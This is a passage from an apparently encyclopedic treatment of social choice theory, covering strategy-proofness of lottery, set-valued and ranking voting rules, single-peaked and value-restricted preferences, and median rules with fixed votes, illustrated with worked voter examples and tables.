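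The reply is weakest where voters' information is wrong as well as unequal. Conitzer and Walsh describe a third candidate whom most voters like but everyone expects to lose. Voters therefore have a reason to choose between the other two, the candidate does badly, and the result seems to confirm the expectation. This can happen even if everyone knows that the candidate is popular, as long as nobody knows that the others know it. Nobody learns how much support the candidate really had, so the mistake can carry over into the next election. An incentive to study other people's likely votes does not help, because voters already predict those votes correctly.

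Tactical voting can also improve results. In an earlier example, three voters chose between B and C, then put the winner against A and the next winner against D. Honest voting elects D, although all three voters prefer C to D. Voters who look ahead can see that A would lose to D in the final round, so a vote for A in the second round is in effect a vote for D. Voters 1 and 2 prefer B to D, so they both vote for B in the second round, even though A is voter 1's favourite. B then beats D in the third. The political scientist Nicholas Miller found more generally that when committees vote on proposals in pairs, tactical voting by everyone narrows the possible results in a way that the majority prefers. In simulations by Aki Lehtinen, tactical voting under some well-known rules gave voters higher average utility than honest voting.

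The revelation principle gives economists who design auctions and other mechanisms a general reason to prefer honest ones. If some mechanism leads to a good outcome when people act tactically, another produces the same outcome when people simply report their preferences, because it in effect carries out the tactics for them. This does not contradict Gibbard's theorem, because here honesty need only be the best policy on average, given what each person expects of the others, and not in every possible case. The principle also assumes that people can work out their best tactics, however hard the calculation. Conitzer and Walsh report that when people cannot, a mechanism that rewards dishonesty sometimes produces better outcomes than any honest one.

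## Whether lotteries, sets of winners or full rankings prevent strategic voting

The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem covers only rules that always name exactly one winner. A rule could instead give each option a probability of winning, name several winners or rank all the options. Whether a voter gains from a false ballot then depends on how that voter compares two lotteries, two sets or two rankings, so each case needs its own definition of strategy-proofness.

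### Lotteries

A lottery rule uses voters' strict rankings to assign each option a probability of being chosen. In *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance*, Gibbard (1977) assumes that voters compare lotteries by expected utility, the average of the options' utilities weighted by their probabilities. A lottery rule is strategy-proof if no voter can raise her expected utility with a false ballot, for any utilities consistent with her true ranking.

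Some lottery rules are strategy-proof. Random dictatorship draws one ballot at random and elects its top option. A voter's ballot matters only if it is drawn, and then she does best if it ranks her true favourite first. Unlike an ordinary dictatorship, this rule is anonymous. Another strategy-proof rule draws two options at random and holds a majority vote between them.

Gibbard proved that every strategy-proof lottery rule is a mixture of rules that use only one voter's ballot and rules under which only two fixed options can win. If there are at least three options and the rule must never elect one that everybody ranks below another, the only strategy-proof rule is random dictatorship, which elects the top choice on a randomly drawn ballot, though some ballots may have a better chance of being drawn than others.

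The price is that random dictatorship ignores everything below first place. Suppose 100 voters rank four options:

| Voters | First | Second | Third | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | x | z | y | w |
| 45 | y | z | x | w |
| 10 | w | z | x | y |

Random dictatorship elects w with a probability of 10 per cent, although 90 voters rank it last. It never elects z, which beats x and y by 55 to 45 each and w by 90 to 10. If every voter values their first to fourth choices at 10, 8, 1 and 0, electing z is worth 8 to everyone, while the lottery is worth 4.95 to each of those 90 voters and 1.45 to each of the other 10. Gibbard showed that, with three or more options, the only strategy-proof rules that never produce a lottery when everyone would prefer another one are outright dictatorships.

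The vote between two random options does better here. It elects z half the time, x a third of the time, y a sixth of the time and w never. But in the 21-voter election it elects D one time in six, when the draw pairs D with A, even though every voter prefers B to D.

### Lotteries that favour Condorcet winners

Under a strategy-proof lottery rule, swapping two neighbouring options on one ballot can change only those two options' probabilities. If the swap changed any other option's probability, it would also change the total probability of the options ranked above some point on the ballot. A voter who cared mainly about getting one of those higher-ranked options would then gain by making the swap or by undoing it.

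This rules out any method that is certain to elect the Condorcet winner whenever there is one. In Condorcet's example, with the ballots A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B, each voter can make her second choice the Condorcet winner by swapping it with her first. If voter 2 swaps B and C, C is certain to win, so A has no chance, and it therefore had none before the swap. The other two swaps rule out B and C in the same way, but some option must win.

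Brandt, Lederer and Romen (2022), in *Relaxed Notions of Condorcet-Consistency and Efficiency for Strategyproof Social Decision Schemes*, prove that with m options and at least three voters, no strategy-proof lottery rule can guarantee a Condorcet winner a probability above 2/m. That is 50 per cent with four options and 20 per cent with ten. Picking two options at random and holding a majority vote between them reaches this limit, and no other anonymous and neutral strategy-proof rule does. They also show, for example, that if a strategy-proof rule for four options never gives more than 5 per cent to an option that everybody ranks below the same other option, it must be equivalent to using random dictatorship with a probability of at least 80 per cent.

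These results require a rule to be strategy-proof for voters with any utilities, which may be more than necessary. In *Strategyproof Randomized Social Choice for Restricted Sets of Utility Functions*, Lederer (2025) instead assumes that all voters share one known pattern of utilities, such as 10 for the first choice, 8 for the second, 5 for the third and 0 for the last. He proves that even then, whatever the pattern, no lottery rule that always elects the Condorcet winner when there is one is strategy-proof. The theorem covers elections with at least four options and five, seven, or at least nine voters.

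For the pattern 10, 8, 5, 0, the proof adds a fourth option, D, in third place on each of Condorcet's ballots. Each voter can make her second choice certain to win by ranking it first, so to prevent lying, honest voting must give each voter at least 8, or 24 in total. But A, B and C are each worth 18 to the three voters together, and D is worth 15. No lottery can give them more than 18 in total, so at least one voter gains by lying.

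This argument works whenever the gap between first and second choice is smaller than the gap between second and last. For utilities such as 10, 3, 2 and 0, Lederer uses five voters and has the false ballots create a cycle instead of breaking one. Three of the voters can each avoid a Condorcet winner they rank third by casting such a ballot. To deter all three, the lottery in the cycle would have to give each a utility of at most 2, for a total of 6, but any lottery gives them a total of at least 9. Adding pairs of voters with opposite rankings extends the proof to larger odd numbers of voters, and doubling every ballot extends it to even numbers from ten upwards.

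With three options, the second choice is also the second from last, and the two arguments rule out every pattern of utilities except even spacing, such as 2, 1 and 0. With evenly spaced utilities, a group can elect the Condorcet winner when there is one and otherwise give all three options an equal chance. That lottery is worth as much to a voter as their second choice, so a voter in Condorcet's example gains nothing by making the second choice certain. For an odd number of voters, this is the only strategy-proof rule of its kind.

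Requiring a rule to elect any option that more than half the voters rank first is less demanding. Lederer describes a rule that always elects such an option if there is one, and otherwise draws with equal chances from the options that at least one voter ranks first. It is strategy-proof for voters who value their favourite enough, which is hardest to achieve for voters who are nearly indifferent between their first two choices. For example, if there are five options and a voter values the lower four at 3, 2, 1 and 0, the favourite must be worth at least 9 to that voter.

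### Sets of winners

Many voting rules can end in a tie. Gibbard argued that it makes no sense to study manipulation under such a rule without specifying how the group breaks ties, and that a rule that breaks them by chance is really a lottery rule. Duggan and Schwartz (2000), in *Strategic manipulability without resoluteness or shared beliefs*, object that voters often cannot know the odds. For example, when the House of Representatives chose the president after the American presidential election of 1824, the outcome surprised some voters more than others.

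Duggan and Schwartz therefore let voters hold different beliefs about how a tie will be broken. They count a false ballot as profitable only if, whatever probabilities the voter attaches to the old winners and to the new ones, some utilities that fit her ranking make the new set better. With finitely many options, this condition holds exactly when the voter would gain as an optimist, who judges a set by its best member, or as a pessimist, who judges it by its worst.

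Their theorem is that with three or more options, no rule meets all of these conditions:

- No optimist or pessimist can ever gain from a false ballot.
- Every option is among the winners in some profile.
- No voter's favourite is always the sole winner.
- There is a single winner when all voters have the same ranking, and also when one of them exchanges her top two options.

The last condition is mild in a large electorate, but the theorem needs some limit on ties. Consider the rule that elects every option that at least one voter ranks first. An optimist can't gain by misreporting her ranking, because her favourite is always among the winners. A pessimist can't remove the other voters' favourites, and putting another option first can only replace her own favourite with something worse. This rule meets the first three conditions, but it produces a tie even if only one voter in 100 has a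 different first choice from the rest. In the 100-voter example it elects x, y and w, but not z.

Alan Taylor gave a better-known version of the theorem. If every option can win alone and no optimist or pessimist can gain from a false ballot, there is a weak dictator, a voter whose favourite is always among the winners. Ianovski (2016), in *Two statements of the Duggan-Schwartz theorem*, proves that Taylor's version is equivalent to the one Duggan and Schwartz first circulated in 1992. A weak dictator has much less power than a dictator. For example, every voter is a weak dictator under the rule that elects each voter's favourite.

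*Condorcet's Principle and the Preference Reversal Paradox* (2017) points out that with three or more voters, a rule that makes every Condorcet winner the sole winner cannot have a weak dictator. Some optimist or pessimist can therefore manipulate it. If the rule declares a tie between all three options in Condorcet's example, voter 2, who likes A least, can make C the sole winner by ranking it first. A pessimist would prefer this to a tie that might end in A.

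A voter who is neither an optimist nor a pessimist might hesitate, because the tie could also have ended in her favourite, B. Under a weaker test proposed by Jerry Kelly, a false ballot counts as profitable only if every new winner is at least as good for the voter as every old one. *On the Indecisiveness of Kelly-Strategyproof Social Choice Functions* (2021) lists the Smith set, under the name "top cycle", among the rules that pass. So a group can have a strategy-proof majority rule if voters lie only when they cannot lose by it and the group accepts that every option may be among the winners.

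The Duggan–Schwartz theorem covers only rules under which every option can win alone, so it doesn't apply to committees that must have several members. In *Manipulability of consular election rules*, Ianovski and Wilson (2016) prove that a strategy-proof rule for electing exactly two winners, like the consuls of ancient Rome, has a dictator unless it consists of two separate elections with no candidates in common. For example, one voter could choose a consul from one list of candidates, and another voter could choose from a separate list.

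### Full rankings

When a group ranks all the options, each voter has more to care about than which option comes first. Lederer (2026), in *The Impossibility of Strategyproof Rank Aggregation*, measures a voter's satisfaction by the Kemeny distance, the number of pairs of options that her ranking and the collective ranking put in opposite orders. A ranking rule is strategy-proof if no voter can bring the collective ranking closer to her true one by reporting a false one. The rules he studies never produce ties.

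The Kemeny rule seems well suited to this measure, since it chooses the ranking with the smallest total distance from the voters' rankings. But with four options it is manipulable. Suppose five voters rank the options as follows:

| Voter | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 1 | a, b, c, d |
| 2 | c, d, a, b |
| 3 | d, b, a, c |
| 4 | b, c, d, a |
| 5 | a, d, c, b |

The Kemeny rule gives d, a, b, c, at a total distance of 13. If voter 4 falsely reports c, b, d, a, the rule gives c, d, a, b. The distance from her true ranking to the result falls from 4 to 3, so she gains by this measure, but her favourite, b, drops from third place to last. A voter who cared mainly about b would not misreport in this way, so whether a false report helps a voter depends on the choice of distance.

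With three options, the Kemeny rule with suitable tie-breaking is strategy-proof. It is also anonymous, respects unanimous preferences and follows the majority ranking whenever there is one. Suppose it breaks the tie in Condorcet's example in favour of A, B, C. If voter 2 moves C to the top, the result becomes C, A, B. This was a gain for her when only the winner mattered, because she prefers C to A. But as full rankings, both results disagree with her true ranking, B, C, A, on two pairs, so she gains nothing.

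Lederer proves that with four or more options, no strategy-proof rule always follows the majority ranking when one exists. The written proof covers nine or more voters, except 10, 12, 14 and 16. For exactly four options, a computer search extends the result to any group of three or more voters.

The proof uses two profiles of nine voters that contain majority cycles and differ only in voter 3's ballot. In either profile, changing any one of several ballots removes the cycle, so the rule must then give the majority ranking. Strategy-proofness therefore limits how far the result in the cyclic profile can be from the ranking of each voter who cast one of those ballots. Of the 24 possible rankings, only a, d, c, b satisfies all the limits in the first profile, and only d, c, b, a does in the second. Voter 3's true ranking in the first profile is d, b, a, c, which is at distance 3 from the first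 result and 2 from the second, so voter 3 gains by casting the ballot from the second profile.

Lederer's main theorem does not mention majorities. It shows that no anonymous and strategy-proof ranking rule satisfies weak Pareto in these cases:

- There are five or more options and an even number of voters.
- There are four options and the number of voters is a multiple of four.

The conditions on the number of voters matter, because rules that meet all three requirements exist for four options with three or five voters. For five or more options and an odd number of voters (three or more), Lederer proves an impossibility only under a stronger version of weak Pareto, in which the result must also follow a preference shared by all voters but one. Anonymity cannot be weakened to non-dictatorship, because some strategy-proof rules respect unanimity and have no dictator but treat voters unequally.

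The proof begins with two small cases, five options with two voters and four options with four voters. The first case has 14,400 profiles, each with 120 possible results. Lederer wrote the requirements for this case as a logical formula with 227,880 variables and about 59 million clauses, and a solver showed in less than a minute that it cannot be satisfied. A written proof of this case takes more than 20 pages and uses strategy-proofness more than 3,000 times. Manuel Eberl checked the entire theorem with the proof assistant Isabelle.

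Two arguments extend the impossibility from small cases to larger ones. If a suitable rule existed for six options, a group could use it for five by adding a sixth at the bottom of every ballot and deleting it from the result. If one existed for four voters, two voters could use it by each casting their ballot twice.

### How much a voter can gain

Voters might be able to manipulate a rule but gain too little for it to be worth the trouble. Lederer measures this gain with the incentive ratio. This divides the number of pairs on which a voter agrees with the result after lying by the number on which she agrees after voting honestly, and takes the largest value over all profiles. A strategy-proof rule has a ratio of 1.

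| Rule | Ratio with m options (m ≥ 4) | Ratio with ten options |
|---|---|---|
| Plurality rule, Borda count and other scoring rules | No limit | No limit |
| Kemeny rule | Between m(m − 1)/2 − m and m(m − 1)/2 | Between 35 and 45 |
| Minimal Compromise rule | m − 2 | 8 |

Scoring rules put no limit on the ratio by which a voter can gain from lying, because a voter who disagrees with the result on every pair can sometimes change it in her favour, and any gain from zero is an infinite ratio. The absolute gain can still be modest, since under plurality rule with m options a lie can win her at most m − 2 more pairs, or 8 of the 45 with ten options. Under the Borda count with ten options, she can go from none to roughly 25. Under the Kemeny rule, a voter who agrees with the result on only one pair can sometimes obtain almost her entire ranking by lying.

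The Minimal Compromise rule orders the options by the worst place that any voter gives them. No rule that respects unanimity and scores each option only by how many voters put it in each place has a lower ratio. But a single voter can send an option to the bottom group by ranking it last, and in a large electorate nearly every option is somebody's last choice. Most options then tie, and a fixed tie-breaking order decides the ranking.

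## Restricted preferences under which majority rule meets the conditions

Arrow's theorem and the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem both assume an unrestricted domain. But voters' rankings often follow a pattern, and some patterns make majority cycles impossible. If a group can count on such a pattern, it can keep majority rule by dropping the unrestricted domain condition.

### Options on a line

In the 2000 American presidential election, Nader stood furthest to the left, followed by Gore, Bush and Pat Buchanan. A voter whose favourite was Gore might have put either Nader or Bush second, but probably not Buchanan, because Bush stood between Gore and Buchanan. Preferences are single-peaked if the options can be placed in one left-to-right order so that every voter likes them less and less moving away from her favourite in either direction. *Bloc Voting on Single Peaked Preferences* (2026) describes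 this as a rule that no voter can "skip" a candidate. Voters must share the same order, but they can disagree about how far apart the candidates are and who is best.

Of the 24 strict rankings of four candidates, eight fit a given order. With ten candidates, only 512 of more than 3.6 million do.

The economist Duncan Black showed in 1948 that with single-peaked preferences and an odd number of voters, the median voter's favourite beats every rival. Suppose 101 voters have single-peaked preferences over the four candidates, and 3 favour Nader, 49 Gore, 48 Bush and 1 Buchanan. If the voters are ordered from left to right by favourite, the median voter is the 51st, who favours Gore. Gore beats Bush by 52 to 49, because Nader's three supporters also prefer Gore to Bush. Gore beats Buchanan by at least as much and Nader by 98 to 3.

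In general, with n voters, let m be the median voter's favourite and let y be any option to the right of m. At least (n + 1)/2 voters have a favourite at m or to the left of it. Moving from m to y takes each of them further from their favourite, so they prefer m to y and m wins. The same argument with left and right exchanged shows that m beats any option to its left.

### Which rankings can produce a cycle

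For three options on a line, single-peakedness means that nobody ranks the middle one last. Sen (1966), in *A Possibility Theorem on Majority Decisions*, proved that a weaker condition, value restriction, is enough to prevent cycles. Value restriction requires that among any three options there is one that no voter ranks first, one that no voter ranks second, or one that no voter ranks last.

Elsholtz and List (2005), in *A simple proof of Sen's possibility theorem on majority decisions*, show why this works by counting votes. Suppose an odd number of voters with strict rankings produce a cycle in which x beats y, y beats z and z beats x.

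1. Add the votes for x over y to the votes for y over z. A voter who ranks x, y, z contributes two votes, a voter who ranks z, y, x contributes none, and every other voter contributes one.
2. Since both majorities exceed half the voters, the total exceeds the number of voters. More voters must therefore rank x, y, z than z, y, x.
3. The same count for the other two pairs of majorities shows that y, z, x must be more common than x, z, y, and z, x, y more common than y, x, z.

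So the cycle needs at least one voter with each of Condorcet's three rankings, xyz, yzx and zxy. A cycle in the opposite direction needs xzy, zyx and yxz. The options x, y and z therefore cannot form a cycle if at least one ranking is missing from each trio. If this holds for every three options, longer cycles are impossible too. If x beats y and y beats z in a longer cycle, either z beats x, which makes a cycle of three, or x beats z and y can be dropped from the cycle. Repeating this step always leads to a cycle of three.

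Value restriction is equivalent to this condition. Any ranking from the first trio and any ranking from the second have exactly one option in the same place. For example, xyz and xzy both have x first, so if nobody holds either ranking, nobody ranks x first.

Each version of the condition has a natural example:

- An option that nobody ranks last may be a compromise, such as a centrist candidate between a left-wing and a right-wing one.
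- An option that nobody ranks first may be a bad compromise, such as half a bridge when the alternatives are a whole bridge and none.
- An option that nobody ranks second may be a candidate who divides opinion sharply. In the French presidential election of 2002, polls suggested that nearly everyone ranked the far-right candidate Jean-Marie Le Pen either first or third against Lionel Jospin and Jacques Chirac.

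The version that applies can differ from one set of three options to the next. In the 21-voter election, every voter ranks A either first or last, and nobody ranks D first among B, C and D, so the majority preference is a ranking.

Value restriction is sufficient but not necessary for avoiding majority cycles. If four voters rank x, y, z, three rank y, z, x and two rank z, x, y, majority rule produces a cycle. If the numbers are instead five, two and two, there is no cycle, because the five are a majority. A test that ignores how many voters hold each ranking cannot tell these two cases apart. Elsholtz and List therefore doubt that an appealing generalisation of Sen's condition exists.

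With an even number of voters, ties can prevent majority rule from producing a ranking, even when preferences are single-peaked. This happens in the earlier example, where one voter ranks the options z, x, y and the other ranks them y, z, x, so their preferences are single-peaked with z in the middle. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes one remedy, which is to add a "phantom" voter whose ranking never changes. If the phantom ranks the options x, z, y, the majority ranking is z, x, y. The rule still meets weak Pareto, because the two real voters together can outvote the phantom, and Arrow's form of IIA, because the phantom's ranking is the same in every profile. But it is no longer neutral, since the phantom favours x over y.

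### Comparing majority rule with its rivals

Dasgupta and Maskin (2008), in *On the Robustness of Majority Rule*, asked which voting rule performs well for the widest variety of restricted preferences. A rule works well on a set of allowed rankings if it meets five conditions whenever all voters' rankings come from that set: Pareto, anonymity, neutrality, IIA and decisiveness. Their IIA is Nash's condition that a winner still wins when losing options drop out. Decisiveness means that the rule names exactly one winner, except in a few profiles with exact ties. (It has nothing to do with decisive groups.)

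Dasgupta and Maskin make ties rare by treating the electorate as a continuum, so a candidate's support is a percentage rather than a count. Two candidates then tie under majority rule only if the electorate splits exactly in half. Earlier work had assumed an odd number of voters, which Dasgupta and Maskin found unappealing because it "presumably holds only half the time".

Majority rule can violate only decisiveness, while plurality rule and the Borda count can violate only independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA). The table shows when each rule works well.

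| Rule | What must hold for every three options |
|---|---|
| Majority rule | At least one ranking is missing from each of the two cyclic trios |
| Plurality rule | There is an option that nobody ranks first |
| Borda count | There is an option that everybody ranks in the same place |

For every three options, the Borda count needs at least four of the six possible rankings to be missing, while majority rule and plurality rule need only two. Plurality rule's condition is still stricter than majority rule's, because it implies value restriction but value restriction does not imply it.

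An example with 100 voters shows the difference:

| Voters | First | Second | Third | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 47 | x | y | z | w |
| 49 | y | z | x | w |
| 4 | w | x | y | z |

These three rankings contain no cycle, and x beats each rival head to head. Plurality rule elects y with 49 first places, but if w drops out, x wins 51 to 49. The Borda count also elects y, with 245 points to 198 for x, but if z drops out, x wins 147 to 145. Neither w nor z comes close to winning under either rule.

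Dasgupta and Maskin proved that majority rule works well on every set of rankings where any other rule does. They also proved that if a rule ever disagrees with majority rule on a set where majority rule works well (exact ties aside), that rule fails to work well on some set where majority rule does.

Every one of the five conditions matters. Without it, another rule does at least as well:

| Condition dropped | Rule that does at least as well |
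|---|---|
| Pareto | Minority rule, under which the less popular of two options wins |
| Anonymity | Dictatorship |
| Neutrality | Unanimity rule with a fixed order of precedence |
| IIA | Plurality rule and the Borda count |
| Decisiveness | Supermajority rules, such as a two-thirds requirement |

Under the unanimity rule in the table, an option beats every option after it in the fixed order unless everyone prefers the later one. This rule is not neutral between options, so the case for majority rule depends partly on requiring neutrality.

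### Adding strategy-proofness

In their 2020 paper, Dasgupta and Maskin add strategy-proofness, including against groups of voters who misreport their rankings together. Majority rule meets all six conditions on a set of rankings exactly when the set contains no Condorcet cycle, and no other rule meets all six on any set. In 2008 they showed only that no other rule works well on more sets of rankings.

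For the main step, suppose a rule chooses between two options, x and y, and elects y even though 55 per cent of voters prefer x and 45 per cent prefer y.

1. By neutrality and anonymity, the rule must elect x when 55 per cent prefer y and 45 per cent prefer x.
2. In that second case, let a group making up 10 per cent of the electorate, all of whom prefer y, claim to prefer x.
3. The rule now receives 55 per cent for x and 45 per cent for y, and so elects y. The group has gained by lying, which contradicts strategy-proofness.

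Independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA) extends the result from two options to many. Suppose a rule elects y although a majority prefers x to y. By IIA, y must still win if all the other options drop out, but then the rule elects the minority's choice between two options, which the two-option result rules out. So only a Condorcet winner can win. Pareto is needed for pairs that all the allowed rankings order the same way, because no voter can then report the opposite order. No rule meets the conditions on a set of rankings that contains a cycle. Voters can divide among the three rankings in the cycle so that each option loses to another by a clear majority, and whichever option wins, the same contradiction follows.

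Getting 10 per cent of the electorate to lie together is hard, so Dasgupta and Maskin show that the result holds even if only very small groups can do so. Suppose the rule resists every group smaller than 1 per cent. If 50.4 per cent prefer x, the argument above needs a group of only 0.8 per cent, so x must win. Suppose instead that 50.9 per cent prefer x but y wins. If 0.5 per cent of voters, all supporters of x, claimed to prefer y, reported support for x would fall to 50.4 per cent and x would win. They would gain by lying, so the rule must elect x at 50.9 per cent too. Further small steps extend this to every majority. With a finite number of voters, the rule only needs to resist lies by individuals.

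For two options, May's positive responsiveness already implies strategy-proofness and decisiveness, so the theorem generalises May's. Dasgupta and Maskin say they could have used Arrow's IIA instead of Nash's, as Maskin did in a 1995 paper.

### Lies that break the pattern

These results assume that voters who lie still report an allowed ranking. This is reasonable in some cases. Suppose a town must choose how much to spend on a park, with everyone paying an equal share. Each citizen names an amount, and the town spends the median. Citizens can report only a favourite amount, so nobody can submit a ranking that is not single-peaked. But Dasgupta and Maskin concede that in a presidential election, nobody is likely to know in advance which rankings voters may hold.

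Suppose three equal blocs of voters rank the options A, C, B; B, C, A; and C, A, B. Their preferences are single-peaked with C in the middle, and C beats each rival by two to one. If the first bloc reports A, B, C instead, the majority preferences form a cycle, so there is no Condorcet winner.

Dasgupta and Maskin extend majority rule to such cases by drawing the winner at random from the Smith set, which here contains all three options. They prove that this rule still meets all the conditions when voters' true rankings contain no cycle, even if voters can report any ranking. But they count a lie as successful only if no member of the lying group could get a worse result than from honest voting. The first bloc's lie doesn't count as successful because it might elect B. Yet if the bloc's members value A at 10, C at 3 and B at 0, the draw gives them an average value of 4.3, while honest voting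 gives them 3. The guarantee therefore holds only for voters who are deterred by any risk of a worse result.

If the rule always resolved this cycle in favour of A, the first bloc would certainly gain. As the section on strategic voting showed, every Condorcet-consistent rule that always names one winner is manipulable. Campbell and Kelly (2003), in *A strategy-proofness characterization of majority rule*, add that under any such rule, a voter can gain by casting a false ballot even when the honest ballots produce a Condorcet winner.

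Knowing only that the options lie on some line does not help either. *Manipulation and Single-Peakedness* (Penn, Patty and Gailmard, 2011) proves that if a voting method does not fix the left-to-right order in advance, groups can manipulate it unless it is a dictatorship. This result does not apply to the park example because amounts of money have an order that everyone knows.

### The widest domain

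Campbell and Kelly restrict whole profiles instead of individual rankings. Their domain contains every profile of strict rankings that has a Condorcet winner. They prove that if the number of voters is odd and at least three options can win, majority rule is the only strategy-proof rule on this domain that is not a dictatorship. They do not assume anonymity, neutrality or IIA, and they consider only misreporting by individual voters.

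Campbell and Kelly's result depends heavily on its large domain. Suppose the options x, y and z lie on a line in that order, and a group always elects the leftmost of the voters' favourites. This rule is strategy-proof when preferences are single-peaked. But Campbell and Kelly's domain also allows two voters to rank y first while the third ranks z, x, y, which is not single-peaked because the middle option is ranked last. Honest voting then elects y, but the third voter can get x, which they prefer to y, by ranking x first.

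Under this approach, no voter can tell whether her own ranking is allowed without knowing what the others will report. Campbell and Kelly accept that this limits the use of their result, but add that single-peakedness also requires voters to know the common order.

Their theorem also depends on the number of voters being odd. With two voters, a Condorcet winner exists only if both rank the same option first. A rule that elects the first voter's second choice is then strategy-proof, because neither voter alone can report a different favourite without leaving the domain. For even numbers of four or more, Campbell and Kelly could neither prove the result nor find a counterexample, but they did prove it for rules that neither single voters nor pairs of voters can manipulate.

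### Median rules with fixed votes

When preferences are single-peaked and the order is known, giving up neutrality allows many other strategy-proof rules. Suppose three councillors must set a budget between 0 and 10, and their ideal figures are 2, 5 and 9. The median is 5. The councillor who wants 9 cannot raise it, because a report of 5 or more leaves it unchanged and a report below 5 lowers it. Similarly, the councillor who wants 2 cannot lower it, and the third already has what she wants. Taking the average would not be strategy-proof, because the councillor who wants 9 could raise the result from 5.33 to 5.67 by asking for 10.

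Hervé Moulin showed in 1980 that the argument still works if the group adds fixed votes to the real ones. As *Comparing median voter schemes* (2016) describes his rules, n voters report their favourites, the rule adds n + 1 fixed numbers, and the median of all 2n + 1 numbers wins. Moulin proved that every anonymous, strategy-proof rule that uses only the voters' favourites has this form. With three councillors there are four fixed votes:

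| Fixed votes | Result for 2, 5 and 9 | What the rule does |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 10, 10 | 5 | Chooses the median favourite |
| 0, 0, 0, 10 | 2 | Chooses the lowest favourite |
| 0, 10, 10, 10 | 9 | Chooses the highest favourite |
| 0, 4, 4, 10 | 4 | Keeps 4 unless all three want more or all three want less |
| 4, 4, 4, 4 | 4 | Always chooses 4 |

Under the fourth rule, if all three councillors want more than 4, the budget rises to the lowest of their figures. A group could use such a rule to protect an existing budget while still allowing a unanimous change.

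These rules also work for even numbers of voters, because the total number of votes, 2n + 1, is always odd. With four voters, however, there are five fixed votes, which cannot be divided equally between the two ends of the scale. If three are at 0 and two at 10, the rule chooses the lower of the two middle favourites, so it is biased towards small budgets. When there are only two options, each fixed vote must be for one of them, and Moulin's rules become the quota rules described earlier. With seven voters there are eight fixed votes, and anywhere from zero to eight of them can be for x, which gives the nine quota rules.

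### Choosing an interval

Some groups have to choose a range instead of a point, such as the opening hours of a library. Yu (2026), in *Strategy-proof interval aggregation*, assumes that each person has an ideal interval and prefers interval A to interval B if A's start lies between B's start and the ideal start, and A's end lies between B's end and the ideal end. The median rule takes the median of the ideal starts and the median of the ideal ends. If three people want 9 to 12, 10 to 17 and 14 to 16 o'clock, the library opens from 10 to 16.

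Strategy-proofness and anonymity again lead to median rules with fixed votes, where the fixed votes are now intervals. Yu adds efficiency, which requires that no other interval would make someone better off without making anyone worse off. Only the plain median rule meets all three conditions when the number of people is odd, and no rule does when it is even.

The rule that takes the earliest start and the earliest end shows how rules other than the median fail. Suppose two people want the library open from 9 to 17, and a third wants it open only momentarily at 12. The rule gives 9 to 12. All three may prefer opening from 12 to 17, the first two because they care more about late closing than early opening, and the third because he dislikes early opening more than late closing. The median rule gives 9 to 17, which is ideal for two of them. An even number of people has no middle start or end,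 so any anonymous rule must favor one direction and fails in a similar example.

Groups can manipulate the median rule by trading votes. Suppose three people want 9 to 16, 11 to 14 and 10 to 15, so the rule gives 10 to 15. The first cares mostly about the start and the second mostly about the end. If both report 9 to 14, the rule gives 9 to 14. The first gets the ideal start and the second the ideal end, and each prefers this result despite an extra hour's error at the other end. Yu proves that the only strategy-proof rules that resist such groups either keep one end of the interval constant or respond to one person's report. By contrast, when the choice is a point on a single line, no group of any size can manipulate the median.

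### Several dimensions

When policies vary in several dimensions, single-peaked preferences on each dimension do not prevent majority cycles. In the earlier example of three councillors whose ideal budgets for schools and roads form a triangle, every policy loses a majority vote to some other policy.

A group can still take the median for each item separately, but with three or more items, everyone may prefer another policy to the result. Suppose each of three councillors wants to spend 10 on a different one of three items and nothing on the others. Two of the three want to spend nothing on any given item, so every median is zero. If each councillor prefers policies closer to her ideal point, all of them would rather spend 3 on each item, which is about 8.2 from every ideal point, than spend nothing, which is 10 away. Yu cites a theorem by Klaus Nehring and Clemens Puppe that, in settings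 of this general kind with more than two dimensions, strategy-proof and efficient rules are almost dictatorial.

Caplin and Nalebuff (1991) recover part of Black's result by raising the majority needed to change a policy. If voters' preferences cluster in a reasonably regular way, no rival can win 64 per cent of the votes against the mean voter's favourite policy. This threshold does not rise with the number of dimensions, whereas Greenberg's rule, which needs no assumption about the distribution of preferences, requires more than 90 per cent for a budget with ten items. The drawback is that smaller majorities can no longer change the policy.

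### Do real preferences fit?

There is strong evidence that Condorcet winners nearly always exist in large public elections, but it is not evidence that voters' preferences are single-peaked, and direct evidence of that is thin. *Eliciting Single-Peaked Preferences Using Comparison Queries* (2014) could cite no empirical study of how often they are. The paper suggests that preferences are probably single-peaked when the left, centre and right each have one clear candidate. They would fit the pattern imperfectly if a few voters cared about the candidates' looks, and would not fit it if the election involved several unrelated issues.

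Exact single-peakedness seems to arise mainly when voters hardly disagree. The rankings collected in *Collecting, Classifying, Analyzing, and Using Real-World Elections* include 79 single-peaked elections, and in 78 of them all the voters had the same favourite. Majority rule would choose that favourite even if preferences were not single-peaked. In a large electorate with real disagreement, each possible ranking of three candidates is likely to be held by at least one voter, and a single voter can be enough to break value restriction.

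Cycles do not appear as soon as the pattern breaks, however. The vote count by Elsholtz and List shows that a cycle requires three rankings each to be more common than its reverse. Suppose that 16 of 100 voters rank a centrist, C, last:

| Voters | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 | L | C | R |
| 29 | R | C | L |
| 12 | C | L | R |
| 12 | C | R | L |
| 8 | L | R | C |
| 8 | R | L | C |

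All six rankings occur, so value restriction fails. But a cycle would need more voters with R, L, C than with C, L, R, or more with L, R, C than with C, R, L, and in each case 8 voters have the first ranking and 12 the second. C beats L by 53 to 47 and R by 55 to 45. A rough left–right pattern is therefore enough to explain why cycles are rare, but the proofs that median rules are strategy-proof need an exact one.

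Some political theorists hope that discussion can make preferences single-peaked. People who talk an issue through may still disagree about what to do but come to agree on what the disagreement is about, which would let them arrange the options along a common dimension. *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy* (List, Luskin and colleagues, 2012) tests this with Deliberative Polls, in which a sample of citizens answers questions before and after learning about and discussing an issue. Participants' preferences were closer to single-peaked afterwards, and greater agreement about the policies did not fully explain the change.

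List and colleagues report that the increase was greater on issues that had attracted little public attention, and among participants who seemed to have deliberated more effectively. So the effect is weakest on prominent issues, where voters arrive with settled views and a cycle would matter most. Organised discussions among volunteers also differ considerably from an election campaign. Critics add that agreement on a single dimension is a strong requirement, because people with different values may reasonably disagree about what an issue is about.

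## How easy and how common strategic voting is

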